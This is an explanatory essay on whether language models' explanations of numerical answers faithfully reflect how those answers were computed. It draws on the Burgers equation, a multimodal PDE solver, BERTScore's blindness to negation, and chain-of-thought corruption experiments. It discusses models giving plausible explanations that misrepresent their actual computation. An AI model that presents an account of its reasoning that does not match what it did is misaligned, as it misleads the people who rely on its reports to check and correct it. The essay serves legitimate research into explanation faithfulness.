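# Do language models' explanations of numerical answers reflect how the answers were computed?

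## What does it mean for an explanation to reflect a computation?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chat systems like ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and scientists now ask them numerical questions, such as a sum, the position of a wave after two seconds, or the solution of a differential equation. The reply usually contains a number and text that explains or describes it. That text can be true, well written and consistent with the number, but still be unrelated to the computation that produced the number. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes that computation.

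A written explanation is much weaker evidence of how an answer was computed for a language model than it is for a student, because of how the model works. People tend to take faithfulness for granted because a student who writes out a long division has normally done one.

### How a language model produces text and numbers

A small program first cuts the input into *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks, single digits or short runs of digits. The number 0.5 may well become three tokens. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*, each of which changes them. The list at one layer and one position in the text is a *hidden state*. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and each of its hidden states has 768 entries. Current models are far larger but work in broadly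 similar ways.

Each layer has two steps. The first, *attention*, moves information between positions. The network multiplies the hidden states by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, then computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of a key and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each position therefore gets a weighted average of the values at its own and earlier positions. In the second step, a small network transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass* and yields one token, which the program adds to the text before starting the next pass.

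A language model therefore produces digits the same way it produces words. Nobody programs in a rule for addition. Training adjusts the matrices until the predictions are good, whether the resulting procedure is the textbook method, a shortcut that works on common cases, or recall of a stored answer. Because each pass has a fixed number of layers, a model can also do better by writing down intermediate results and reading them back in later passes. Written working that comes before the answer is called a *chain of thought*.

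Anyone with access to the network can inspect every number inside it, but still has to work out what the numbers mean. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes deep neural networks as fully transparent in a mathematical sense but largely unintelligible in terms of the system they model. The computation also may not follow a single sequence of steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with √144, for which a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, run a procedure for square roots and match the question to similar ones. A written explanation has to present its steps in order, so it can describe one of these routes or summarise several, but it never records the computation exactly as it happened.

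### A worked example: the inviscid Burgers equation

A simple problem from fluid dynamics helps distinguish the possibilities. The inviscid Burgers equation is u_t + (u²/2)_x = 0, where u is the speed of a fluid at position x and time t, the subscripts denote rates of change in time and space, and "inviscid" means without internal friction. Under this equation, each value of u travels at speed u, so fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it and pulls away from slower fluid behind it.

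Suppose u starts at 1 everywhere to the left of x = 0 and at 0 everywhere to the right. The moving fluid runs into the still fluid, and the jump between them, called a *shock*, persists and travels. The flux, u²/2, is the amount of u that crosses a point per unit of time, so 1/2 enters from the left each second and nothing leaves on the right. A shock moving at speed s adds s × (1 − 0) to the total amount of u each second. This increase must equal the amount that enters, so s = 0.5 and the shock is at x = 1 when t = 2. For other starting values, the same calculation gives s = (u_left + u_right)/2, the average of the values on either side.

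If we swap the values, with 0 on the left and 1 on the right, the moving fluid pulls away from the still fluid and intermediate values fill the gap. After time t the value u has travelled a distance x = ut, so the solution is a ramp, u = x/t, between x = 0 and x = t. This is a *rarefaction*. A jump travelling at speed 0.5 also satisfies the balance. *A Theoretical Introduction to Numerical Analysis*, a textbook that works the problem with the values 2 and 1, explains why mathematicians reject the jump. If we smooth the starting values over a small width ε, the equation has exactly one solution, and as ε shrinks to zero that solution approaches the ramp rather than the jump.

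Suppose a model returns the solution as a list of numbers, along with the sentence "A shock forms." If the fluid starts from 1 and 0 and the numbers have a step at x = 1, the sentence is true of both the equation and the model's output. If the numbers form a smooth ramp instead, it is true only of the equation. With the swapped start, the sentence is false of the equation, but it fairly describes the output if the model returns the travelling jump that the textbook rejects. (By the textbook's definition such a jump is not a shock, but it looks like the same step on a plot.) If the model correctly returns the ramp, the sentence is false of both. The sentence does not reveal how the model arrived at its numbers in any of these cases.

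### Four properties of an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Much of the later research relies on this distinction. Their example is a system in which a separate component learns to write explanations from ones that people wrote. Training makes the component sound more like people, but its text need not reflect how the system made the decision. They also argue that human judges rate plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with known right answers does not measure faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation of a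 mistake has to describe the mistake.

Two more terms apply to explanations of numerical answers. An explanation is *correct* if it is true of the problem or the physical system, whatever the model did. It is *solution-consistent* if it is true of the numbers the model gave, even if those numbers are wrong.

These can differ. For example, suppose we ask a model where the jump from 1 to 0 is at t = 2. The model uses the left-hand value as the speed and answers x = 2, which is wrong. The table lists four explanations it might give for that answer and how plausible a newcomer to the subject would find each one.

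| Explanation of the answer x = 2 | Plausible | Correct | Solution-consistent | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The still fluid ahead slows the jump, which gets as far as x = 1.5. | yes | no | no | no |
| s = [u²/2]/[u] = 1/2, hence x = 1. | no | yes | no | no |
| The jump stands at x = 2 because the equation contains a 2. | no | no | yes | no |
| The jump moves at the left-hand value, 1, and so reaches x = 2. | yes | no | yes | yes |

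The last row is a faithful account of an error. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that an explanation can faithfully reflect the reasoning behind a wrong answer, and that a convincing explanation can leave out whatever drove the answer. It adds that plausibility depends on the reader's expertise. A specialist, for example, would reject the first and last rows at a glance. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible at all, as a full printout of the hidden states would be.

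Faithfulness and solution-consistency are partly linked. A complete account of a computation determines its result, so an explanation that gets the number wrong cannot be wholly accurate about how the number was computed. But getting the number right does not guarantee that the explanation is accurate. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that agreement between a model's outputs is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the parts of a network that produce the answer and the parts that produce the explanation may not share parameters. They conclude that tests that edit the input and compare outputs measure only self-consistency. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) objects that such tests do provide evidence about the model's actual process, because if changing part of the input shifts the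 answer, the answer depends on that part, and one can check whether the explanation reflects this. The objection seems right, but only up to a point. Changing the right-hand value in the Burgers problem would expose a model that ignores it, but would not distinguish a model that averages the two values from one that looks up the average in a stored table.

A scientist should worry most about an explanation that fails only on faithfulness. Suppose a model halves the left-hand value and multiplies by the time, never using the right-hand value. For the jump from 1 to 0, it correctly answers x = 1. If it then explains that a shock moves at the average of the two values, the explanation is plausible, correct and solution-consistent, but the model didn't use that average. On the textbook's jump from 2 to 1, it would give a speed of 1 instead of the correct 3/2.

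Barez and colleagues say that a faithful explanation must be a correct causal abstraction, which is a simplified description whose steps correspond to real causes within the computation. They give four requirements. Replacing a step with its negation would change the answer (causal relevance), the conclusion must actually come from the steps (causal dependence), the explanation must include every critical cause (completeness), and the steps should meet the normal standards of good reasoning (soundness). One of their examples is a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. Someone plants the line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" in the question. If the model now answers 32 and presents the usual steps without mentioning the planted line, those steps are not the reason for the answer. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, since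 a model can itself reason badly, but then count it among requirements that are jointly necessary. Soundness fits better as a requirement for correctness than for faithfulness, because the model that halves the left-hand value reasons unsoundly, yet an explanation that accurately described its reasoning would be faithful.

Few explanations could fully satisfy all of this. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" because any explanation simplifies and so loses information. They call for measuring faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks or regions of the input. In the Burgers problem, for instance, an explanation might be faithful for jumps between small whole numbers but not for other inputs. There is also no settled way to measure faithfulness. Nobody can directly observe the model's process in the terms an explanation uses, so researchers rely on indirect tests that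 make different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models.

### Where the text stands in relation to the number

How a text could come to be faithful depends on when and where the model produces it.

Text that comes before the number can help to cause it, since later forward passes read that text. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a strict version of this design, in which one model writes an explanation and a separate model predicts the answer from the explanation alone. The answer then has to depend on the text, which, according to the paper, increases faithfulness by design. An ordinary chat model can still read the original question when it writes the digits of its answer, so it can bypass its own working. The working is faithful only if the number follows from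 it and it leaves out no important influence. If "the average is 0.5" is changed to "the average is 0.7" in the middle of the working, the position at t = 2 should move from 1 to 1.4. If it stays at 1, the model did not get its answer from that line.

An explanation that comes after the number cannot have caused it. At most, such a *post hoc* explanation can describe how the number was computed. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that it cannot even do that. A request for an explanation starts another run of next-token prediction, without access to information about the run that produced the answer, so the resulting text could not reflect that run "accurately or otherwise". This argument is slightly too strong. Attention allows later positions to use hidden states from earlier ones, including those that produced the number, so some trace of the computation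 is available. An explanation can also be accurate by luck. For example, a model that recites the textbook rule explains its answer faithfully whenever it happened to use that rule. But nothing in this process makes the explanation accurate, so relying on post hoc explanations in general requires evidence that they are linked to the earlier computation. Asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt does not provide that link, although, as Sarkar points out, the request for an explanation can then affect the answer.

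A joint-output model produces text and numbers from the same input but through separate output parts. One example is the differential-equation solver in *A Multimodal PDE Foundation Model for Prediction and Scientific Text Descriptions* (Negrini, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Given a wave that starts at 1 on the left and 0 on the right, one part can compute its profile while the other writes that a shock forms, simply because 1 is greater than 0. The two outputs agree because both follow from the input, even though neither part used the other's work. To be faithful, the text would have to describe what the numerical part did, and it could do so reliably only by drawing on that part's results or on intermediate steps that both parts use. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) similarly concludes that when a model outputs an answer and a rationale together, the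 rationale cannot be treated as faithful without further investigation.

In the last arrangement, the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the text describes the program, so the arithmetic happens outside the network. For the Burgers problem, the program might compare the two starting values, average them if the left one is larger, and multiply by the time. A faithful explanation has to match what the program does on the given input, including which branch it takes, and the reply has to give the number the program returned. A reader can check both by reading and rerunning the code. A description of the code does not explain how the network came to write that program, which is a separate computation, but often it doesn't need to. For a system that turns plain-language requests into spreadsheet formulas, Sarkar considers it far more important to explain what the formula does than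 how the language model produced it.

### When a scientist needs a faithful explanation

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how somebody reaches an idea from how somebody defends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* calls the first the *context of discovery* and the second the *context of justification*, terms often associated with Hans Reichenbach's work of 1938. Philosophers still dispute how to draw the distinction. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, reports Paul Hoyningen-Huene's suggestion that its core use is to separate descriptive from normative perspectives. This reading fits language models' explanations well, since a faithful explanation describes how the model got its number, while a correct one bears on the normative question of whether anyone should believe the number.

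Duede applies the distinction to neural networks and concludes that their opacity is harmless so long as scientists justify the finding by other means. Neither of his two cases required a faithful account of what the network did. In the first, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and three of the geometric quantities mattered most. From these the mathematicians formed a conjecture, found counterexamples, refined it and proved a theorem, with a proof that does not use the network. In the second, a network forecast the locations of earthquake aftershocks with a score of 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers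 compared its forecasts with known physical quantities and identified three that accounted for nearly all of the variation in the forecasts. The distinction is clearer for the knots, where the result has a proof, than for the aftershocks, where the revised theory has to be justified by its fit with physical principles and data.

The same holds for any numerical answer whose justification a reader can check. A reader can verify in one line the balance that shows the shock stands at x = 1, and the claim would be just as secure if the model had guessed. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanations of itself as arguments for people to assess. They also warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This warning seems to conflict with their advice, but the two are consistent if the warning applies only to explanations that the reader can't check independently.

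A laboratory that asks a model for ten thousand solutions of an equation with no known formula cannot justify each one separately, so its confidence has to rest on the process that produces them. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) makes this point against Duede, arguing that discovery and justification are often intertwined, and that if reliability is what turns true belief into knowledge, then how a model handles error bears on whether its outputs count as knowledge. A good record on past cases is some evidence of reliability. But the model that halves the left-hand value would have a perfect record on jumps down to 0, and only a faithful explanation would warn the user about jumps down to 1. Explanations can help predict how a model will behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the explanations of every model it studied helped other models do this, and the best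 of them corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong.

Diagnosing an error also requires a faithful explanation. If a model puts the shock at x = 2 and explains that it averaged the two values, a scientist will look for a mistake in the multiplication, but the actual fault is that the model never used the right-hand value. Barez and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign. The written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead, so the engineers look for the wrong fault. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) includes both needs in its list of uses for explanation, as learning what to expect of future decisions and assigning blame to a component. Justification, which is also on the list, depends least on faithfulness.

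Whether an explanation needs to be faithful is less clear-cut when the goal is to learn a new method from a model. Suppose a model solves a class of equations better than any published technique and describes how. If the described method works when someone else programs it, it is a good method, and it hardly matters whether the model used it. Faithfulness becomes important when the model's own success is the only reason to believe in the method. If the description is unfaithful, that success came from a different computation, and a scientist who adopts the described method may get none of the model's accuracy.

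## What do models that output a solution and a description together show?

Negrini and colleagues built a differential-equation solver that returns a numerical solution along with a sentence or two of description. Its solutions are accurate on problems like those it trained on, and most of its published descriptions are true. But the part of the model that writes the text has no access to the finished solution, and Negrini and colleagues never compared the descriptions with the model's own solutions.

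### How one input leads to two outputs

A user gives the model an equation, the values of its coefficients and the starting values. The model splits the equation's text into tokens the same way GPT-2 does. A small network converts each value directly into a list of numbers like the one that represents a token, so a coefficient such as 0.003 isn't split into separate digits. The model then combines the text and values into one sequence and passes it through the layers of GPT-2, which Negrini and colleagues took already trained on ordinary text and trained further on equations. The whole model has about 150 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

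After those layers, the model splits into two branches. One writes the description a token at a time, always choosing the most probable next token. The other, the *data decoder*, computes the solution by *cross-attention*, a form of attention whose queries come from a different source than its keys and values. The queries come from the times at which the user wants the solution, and the keys and values come from the processed input. For an equation in space and time, the decoder outputs 128 values for each requested time, one for each point on a grid. It computes the solution at each time separately, so it can return the solution at t = 5 without first computing it at t = 4.

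The branch that writes the text therefore never receives the solution. Replacing every number inside the data decoder with a random one would turn the solution into nonsense but leave the description unchanged. The data decoder doesn't receive the description either, because a mask hides the output text from it during training. The branches share only what GPT-2's layers compute from the input, so any faithfulness in the description would have to come from there. Testing whether both branches rely on the same hidden states would require altering those states and observing both outputs, a method that a later section covers.

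Some descriptions are about how to solve the equation. One example in the paper recommends "forward-time and central-space finite difference methods" for the heat equation, which is sound advice. These methods calculate the temperature at each point a moment later from the current temperatures there and at neighbouring points, then repeat this many times. The network does not step through time in this way. Negrini and colleagues offer these sentences as information about alternative methods and do not claim that they describe the network. But a reader who sees one beside a solution could easily take it for an account of how the model computed that solution.

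### What training rewards

During training, the model adjusts itself to reduce a single number, the *loss*:

L = αL_n + βL_t

L_n = (1/B) Σ ‖u_i − û_i‖² / ‖u_i‖²

L_t = (1/B) Σ CrossEntropy(s_i, ŝ_i)

B is the number of examples in a batch. For the i-th example, u_i is the true solution, û_i is the model's solution, s_i is a reference description, and ŝ_i is the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens. Cross-entropy is higher when the model gives the reference tokens lower probabilities. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11, and one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69. The weights α and β set how much each part of the loss counts.

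No term in the loss contains both û and ŝ, so the loss doesn't measure whether the text agrees with the solution. The two outputs will agree if each matches its reference and the references agree with each other. But when the solution is wrong, the loss favours text that matches the reference over text that describes the solution the model gave. For example, if the data decoder wrongly returns a smooth ramp for the jump from 1 to 0 in the Burgers equation, "A shock forms" has a low loss because it matches the reference. "The jump spreads into a ramp" has a higher loss, even though it correctly describes the model's output.

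### What the tests covered

Negrini and colleagues generated data from 52 families of equations, where a family is one equation with adjustable coefficients. The families include equations for predator and prey populations, oscillators, heat flow and waves, and 27 variants of *conservation laws*, the group that includes the Burgers equation. For each family, they drew 100 sets of coefficients within 10% of a central value, giving 5,200 equations, and combined each equation with 50 or 100 starting conditions. GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote 50 descriptions per family, which cover the equation's mathematical properties, standard methods of solving it, or the behaviour it models.

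The researchers measured numerical error as ‖û − u‖/‖u‖, the size of the error relative to the size of the true solution. They scored each generated description on its similarity to one picked at random from the family's 50, using an automatic measure called BERTScore. They also read 100 descriptions themselves. The table shows which output each test covered.

| Test | Solution: relative error | Description |
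|---|---|---|
| Coefficients within 10% of the central value, as in training | 3.21% on average | mean BERTScore F1 0.937; 100 of 100 consistent with the input when read by hand |
| Coefficients within 20% | 7.78% on average | no test |
| Coefficients within 30% | 11.92% on average | no test |
| Continuing from t = 5 to t = 10, five equations | 7.94% to 29.3% | no test |
| Eight conservation laws, in comparison with ChatGPT | no test | 8 of 8 judged correct |

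The text tests with known conditions all come from the range where the solutions are good. For conservation laws, the average error there was only 1.41%. By comparison, if a step covers half of the 128 grid points, moving it by one point produces an error of 12.5% at that moment. With an average error of 1.41%, the model can rarely have produced ramps in place of steps, so a true description of the equation's behaviour will nearly always fit the model's numbers too. The descriptions in this range are therefore probably solution-consistent, at least where they mention the solution.

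Both outputs follow from the same input, so that agreement is weak evidence that the text is linked to the computation. Cases where the solution is wrong are more informative, but Negrini and colleagues measured only the numbers in those cases. For systems with two changing quantities, such as oscillators, the error reached 25.71% in the widest range. They point out that a small change in the coefficients can move one of these systems, the Duffing oscillator, between periodic and chaotic motion. It would be useful to know whether the description changed with the numbers, with the true behaviour, or not at all.

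The descriptions are also hard to contradict, since the published examples give no positions, times or speeds. The 29.3% error came from extending the advection equation, which moves a profile at constant speed, to t = 10, largely because sharp fronts ended up slightly out of place. A description that mentions no position would fit the misplaced front as well as the correct one.

The reading by hand deserves more weight than the automatic score, because a person notices when a sentence is false. It found no failures in 100 cases, so a failure rate above about 3% is unlikely for inputs of the same kind. But the standard was only whether the description was consistent with the equation and the rest of the input, so a general statement such as "The heat equation models the spread of heat" would pass whatever numbers appeared beside it.

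### Reading a shock from the input

The most interesting descriptions report whether a shock or a rarefaction forms, since these describe the solution itself. Negrini and colleagues present this as a valuable ability, and it would be for a user who has only the equation and the starting values. However, determining which one forms doesn't require solving the equation.

A conservation law has the form u_t + f(u)_x = 0, where f is the flux, and each value u travels at speed f′(u), the rate at which the flux changes with u. If f′ only rises or only falls between the two values at a jump, the jump forms a shock when the left side is faster and opens into a rarefaction when it is slower. For the Burgers equation, f′(u) = u, so a jump from 0 on the left to 1 on the right gives a rarefaction. With the flux f(u) = sin u, the speed is cos u, which is 1 on the left and about 0.54 on the right, so the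 same jump gives a shock. The text branch could get all such cases right by comparing two speeds.

Smooth starting values allow a similar shortcut. In *Partial Differential Equations III & V, Exercise Sheet 3*, Mészáros works through the equation u_t + u³u_x = 0 with starting values that fall smoothly from 1 to 0 over a unit distance. The solution stays smooth until faster fluid first catches up with slower fluid. That happens at a time equal to −1 divided by the steepest downward slope of the starting speed, which is about 0.45 here. The calculation uses only the flux and the starting values.

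The model may not even need the rule, because the text branch may only have to recognise which equation family an input belongs to. In the list of families, nine conservation laws appear three times: once in a basic form, once "with one shock" and once "with rarefaction". It seems that Negrini and colleagues chose starting steps that would produce the intended behaviour and then attached the matching descriptions to the whole family, without measuring anything in the individual solutions. This is an inference from the list, not the code. The paper's appendix gives the equations for families 1 to 34 but no criterion for labelling the shock and rarefaction families, numbered 35 to 52. The inference is supported by an earlier project whose data-generation methods Negrini and colleagues followed. In *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024)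 also sorted their training data into shock and rarefaction sets by the choice of starting step.

Some of the published labels are hard to explain if they came from the solutions. One example labeled as a rarefaction has the flux f(u) = u, for which every value travels at the same speed. A jump then moves along while internal friction gradually blurs it. The blurred jump may look like a ramp on a plot, but it isn't a rarefaction. Yet the model wrote that "a rarefaction wave forms", in agreement with the label.

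Another example, with flux sin u, no friction and an initial condition made of sine waves, is labeled "No shocks". The speed in a repeating wave must decrease somewhere unless it is constant, so without friction a shock must eventually form. If the initial condition were 0.5 + 0.5 sin(πx), the shock would form at about t = 1.1, within the model's usual time range of 0 to 5. The paper omits the actual starting values, and a weak enough wave could stay smooth until t = 5, so the label may be true for the period covered. But it is false as a statement about the equation, and the model's text repeats it.

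The causes given in the text are less reliable than the labels. For the Burgers equation with viscosity (friction within the fluid), the model's description attributes the absence of shocks to viscosity when the starting condition is a sine wave, but describes "one shock forming due to viscosity" when it is a step. The first explanation is reasonable because viscosity smooths out steep changes. The second is wrong because the shock comes from fast fluid running into slow fluid, and viscosity only gives it a finite width.

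Both examples come from a comparison with ChatGPT 3.5 that Negrini and colleagues added to the journal version of their paper in December 2025. They gave both models the same eight conservation laws and asked ChatGPT to describe the equation, the initial condition and any shocks or rarefactions. They judged their own model right on all eight and ChatGPT fully right on two. Their model described the Burgers equation with friction differently for two different initial conditions, so its text responds to the numerical input and not merely to the name of the equation. This is evidence that the description is linked to the input, but not that it is linked to the solution. The comparison also provides little evidence about current chat systems, since ChatGPT 3.5 was already old at the time.

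The scoring in this comparison also depends on the labels. In one case with the flux cos u, ChatGPT described a jump "from a low to a high value" and predicted a shock. Negrini and colleagues counted the prediction as an error because the label was rarefaction. But for values between 0 and 1, the speed −sin u falls as u rises, so an upward jump does give a shock. Either ChatGPT misread the starting values, which the paper omits, or the label is wrong.

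### What BERTScore measures

An automatic score can cover far more text than a person can read, and BERTScore is one of the most common. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it for tasks such as ranking translation systems, where it agreed with human judges better than methods that count shared words. It relies on BERT, an early language model from Google, which turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar one in the other sentence and takes averages:

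R = (1/|x|) Σ_i max_j (x_i · x̂_j)

P = (1/|x̂|) Σ_j max_i (x_i · x̂_j)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here x is the reference sentence, x̂ is the generated sentence, and |x| and |x̂| are their lengths in tokens. Each list, treated as a vector, has length 1, so the dot product x_i · x̂_j is the cosine of the angle between them.

Suppose the reference is "no shock will form" and the model writes "one shock will form". With invented but realistic similarities, "no" and "one" might match at 0.80, the two uses of "shock" at 0.98, "will" at 0.98, and "form" at 0.97. If these are the best matches in both directions, P, R and F1 all equal (0.80 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.97)/4 = 0.9325. The model's sentence means the opposite of the reference but scores almost the same as the model's reported average of 0.937. The same error lowers the score less in a longer sentence. In a sentence of 20 tokens where the other 19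 match at 0.98, the score is 0.971.

Negrini and colleagues write that the descriptions capture shocks and rarefactions "with an F1 score greater than 0.94". This score measures how similar pairs of sentences are in wording. In classification, F1 measures how well a system detects something, so readers could mistake the figure for a rate of correctly identified shocks.

Tests on real sentences confirm that a sentence with its meaning reversed can still score well. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several. In one, researchers used BERTScore and similar measures on 20 pairs of equivalent and negated sentences, and the scores stayed high. In another, researchers damaged sentences step by step, and scores stayed relatively high for negation but fell for other kinds of damage. The weakness seems to start with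 BERT itself, which in an earlier experiment completed a sentence with the same word whether or not the sentence contained "not". Anschütz and colleagues then made two measures much more sensitive to negation by training them on negated sentences, so the fault isn't inherent in automatic scoring.

BERTScore also has trouble with numbers. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested it on financial sentences that differ only in their figures. Sentences reporting a 2% and a 20% revenue increase had a similarity score of 0.97. Sentences reporting 4% and 40% scored as more similar (0.9764) than sentences reporting 3.56% and 4% (0.9639), partly because 3.56 is split into several tokens while 4 and 40 are one token each. BERTScore is still somewhat sensitive to size. When Huang and colleagues randomly changed the number in one sentence, the version with the closest number scored higher than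 the one with the most distant number 92% of the time. But when they compared changes across different sentences, using more specific edits such as adding a decimal or changing the scale, BERTScore ranked only about 48% of pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. The same mechanism would apply to "the shock stands at x = 1" and "the shock stands at x = 10".

Even without reversals, a raw value of 0.937 is difficult to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that scores occupy only a small part of the possible range, and proposed rescaling them to (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. For example, if b were 0.85, 0.937 would become 0.58. The formula in the Negrini paper has no such correction. Negrini and colleagues attribute the gap below 1 to the random choice of reference, since a sentence about the order of an equation may be compared with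 one about a numerical method. That explanation is fair, but it also means that sentences with quite different content can score above 0.9. The paper does not report a simple control, which would be to score the descriptions of shock families against the references for rarefaction families. If those scores were also around 0.93, the measure could not show whether the model had described the right behaviour.

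### Earlier and related models

Models that output both numbers and text developed from models with fewer kinds of output. As Negrini and colleagues describe it, ICON-LM takes a text description of the physics, which identifies the problem, and worked examples, each pairing a starting condition with its solution. It returns only numbers, so it gives no explanation whose faithfulness could be tested.

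PROSE-PDE, a model by Sun and colleagues, outputs both a solution and an equation. It receives 16 snapshots of a system from the first half of a time interval, along with a guess at the governing equation, then predicts the second half and writes a refined equation symbol by symbol. When the guess left out the coefficients, the average error was 1.06% for the solution and 0.768% for the equation. Sun and colleagues scored the solution against the true solution, and scored the equation by applying it and the true equation to random polynomials and comparing the results. As with the later model, each output had its own reference, so the scores did not measure whether the predicted solution obeyed the predicted equation. This is easy to check when the description is an equation, as a later section discusses. Checking a description such as "a rarefaction wave forms" first requires deciding what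 counts as a rarefaction in a list of numbers.

PROSE-PDE hints that outputs can affect each other through shared layers. When Sun and colleagues shifted the training loss from weighting the solution five times as heavily as the equation to the reverse, the error in the solution rose only slightly. They suggest that learning to write equations improves the layers where numbers and symbols mix, which helps the network predict the solution. This is plausible, but it concerns what the network learns in training. It doesn't show that the network uses the equation it writes to compute the solution, and the numerical part of the network has no way to read that equation.

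They also tested numerical prediction alone by training a version without the equation output on shocks, but no rarefactions, for the Burgers equation with friction, and on rarefactions for other equations. It predicted the missing rarefactions with an error of 0.49%, which rose to 2.34% when only one other equation had supplied rarefactions in training. The same design would suit a joint-output model. If the solution correctly showed a rarefaction that training had never paired with that equation, one could check whether the description matched the solution or used the familiar word "shock". Negrini and colleagues tested descriptions only on families that had descriptions in the training data.

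Some models in chemistry and materials science now combine property prediction with language. *Mol-LLM* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2025) presents a general molecular model for tasks that include predicting reactions and properties. *L^2M^3OF*, which covers metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals that can store hydrogen or capture carbon dioxide), reports better results than text-only models in both property prediction and "knowledge generation". Good results on both tasks do not establish that the two outputs agree for any particular crystal. If a model predicts 90% of properties correctly and writes 90% of descriptions correctly, both could be right for as few as 80% of materials. In the other 20%, the model might describe a crystal as highly porous but predict a porosity near zero. Checking for such contradictions requires comparing each description with the value the model predicted for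 the same material, even when that value is wrong.

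## Does working written before the answer produce the answer?

Working can produce the answer that follows it, and the evidence for this is strongest for calculations that a model can't do without writing out the steps. On easy arithmetic, small models usually give the same answer even after someone corrupts a line of their working. Even when working produces the answer, it can leave out things that influenced the answer or include numbers that the model never calculated.

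In the solver that Negrini and colleagues built, neither output could affect the other. A chat model that writes its working first can read both the working and the question when it produces the answer. Suppose someone asks it for the position at t = 4 of a Burgers shock with u = 3 on the left and u = 1 on the right. The model might write "The average is 2" and then "x = 2 × 4 = 8". To get the 8, it could multiply the written 2 by 4, or it could do the whole calculation within its layers from the 3, 1 and 4 in the question. The text looks the same either way, so researchers alter the working and check whether the answer changes.

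### Cutting and corrupting the working

Most of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a chat model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the working short and asked for the answer straight away. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model write the rest, and then asked for the answer. In one problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the working had 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%. This wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

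The model's reliance on its working varied widely across tasks. The working changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied on their working less on most tasks, and that working was less faithful on easier addition problems. Both findings suggest that a model uses its working when it can't solve the problem without it. Replacing the working with rows of dots gave no improvement over omitting it, so the benefit didn't come merely from the extra forward passes.

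Jia and Mu (2026) studied this link in more detail in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In the shock problem, they might change "The average is 2" to "The average is 7". The model could then write 2 × 4 = 8 without mentioning the error (*bypass*), point out the error and then reach 8 (*self-correction*), or write 7 × 4 = 28 (*error propagation*).

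Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, it bypassed the error in 94.5% of cases, corrected it in 1.6% and propagated it in 3.9%. It propagated the error in 22.3% of cases on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its accuracy on the uncorrupted problems fell from 86.5% on GSM8K to 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard.

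That comparison mixes task difficulty with type of error, because Jia and Mu corrupted numbers and operators in GSM8K but inserted false statements in the other two sets. They therefore ran the missing combinations, using long arithmetic expressions from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task. The table shows how often each type of error propagated.

| Type of error | GSM8K word problems | Multistep arithmetic |
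|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

A likely explanation is that the model can recover a corrupted value in a short word problem directly from the question. In a long expression, recovering the value of an inner bracket takes several operations, so the written result may be the only copy the model can use. The size of the error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number and more than doubling it gave propagation rates within 4 percentage points of each other. This suggests the model was not just rejecting absurd values.

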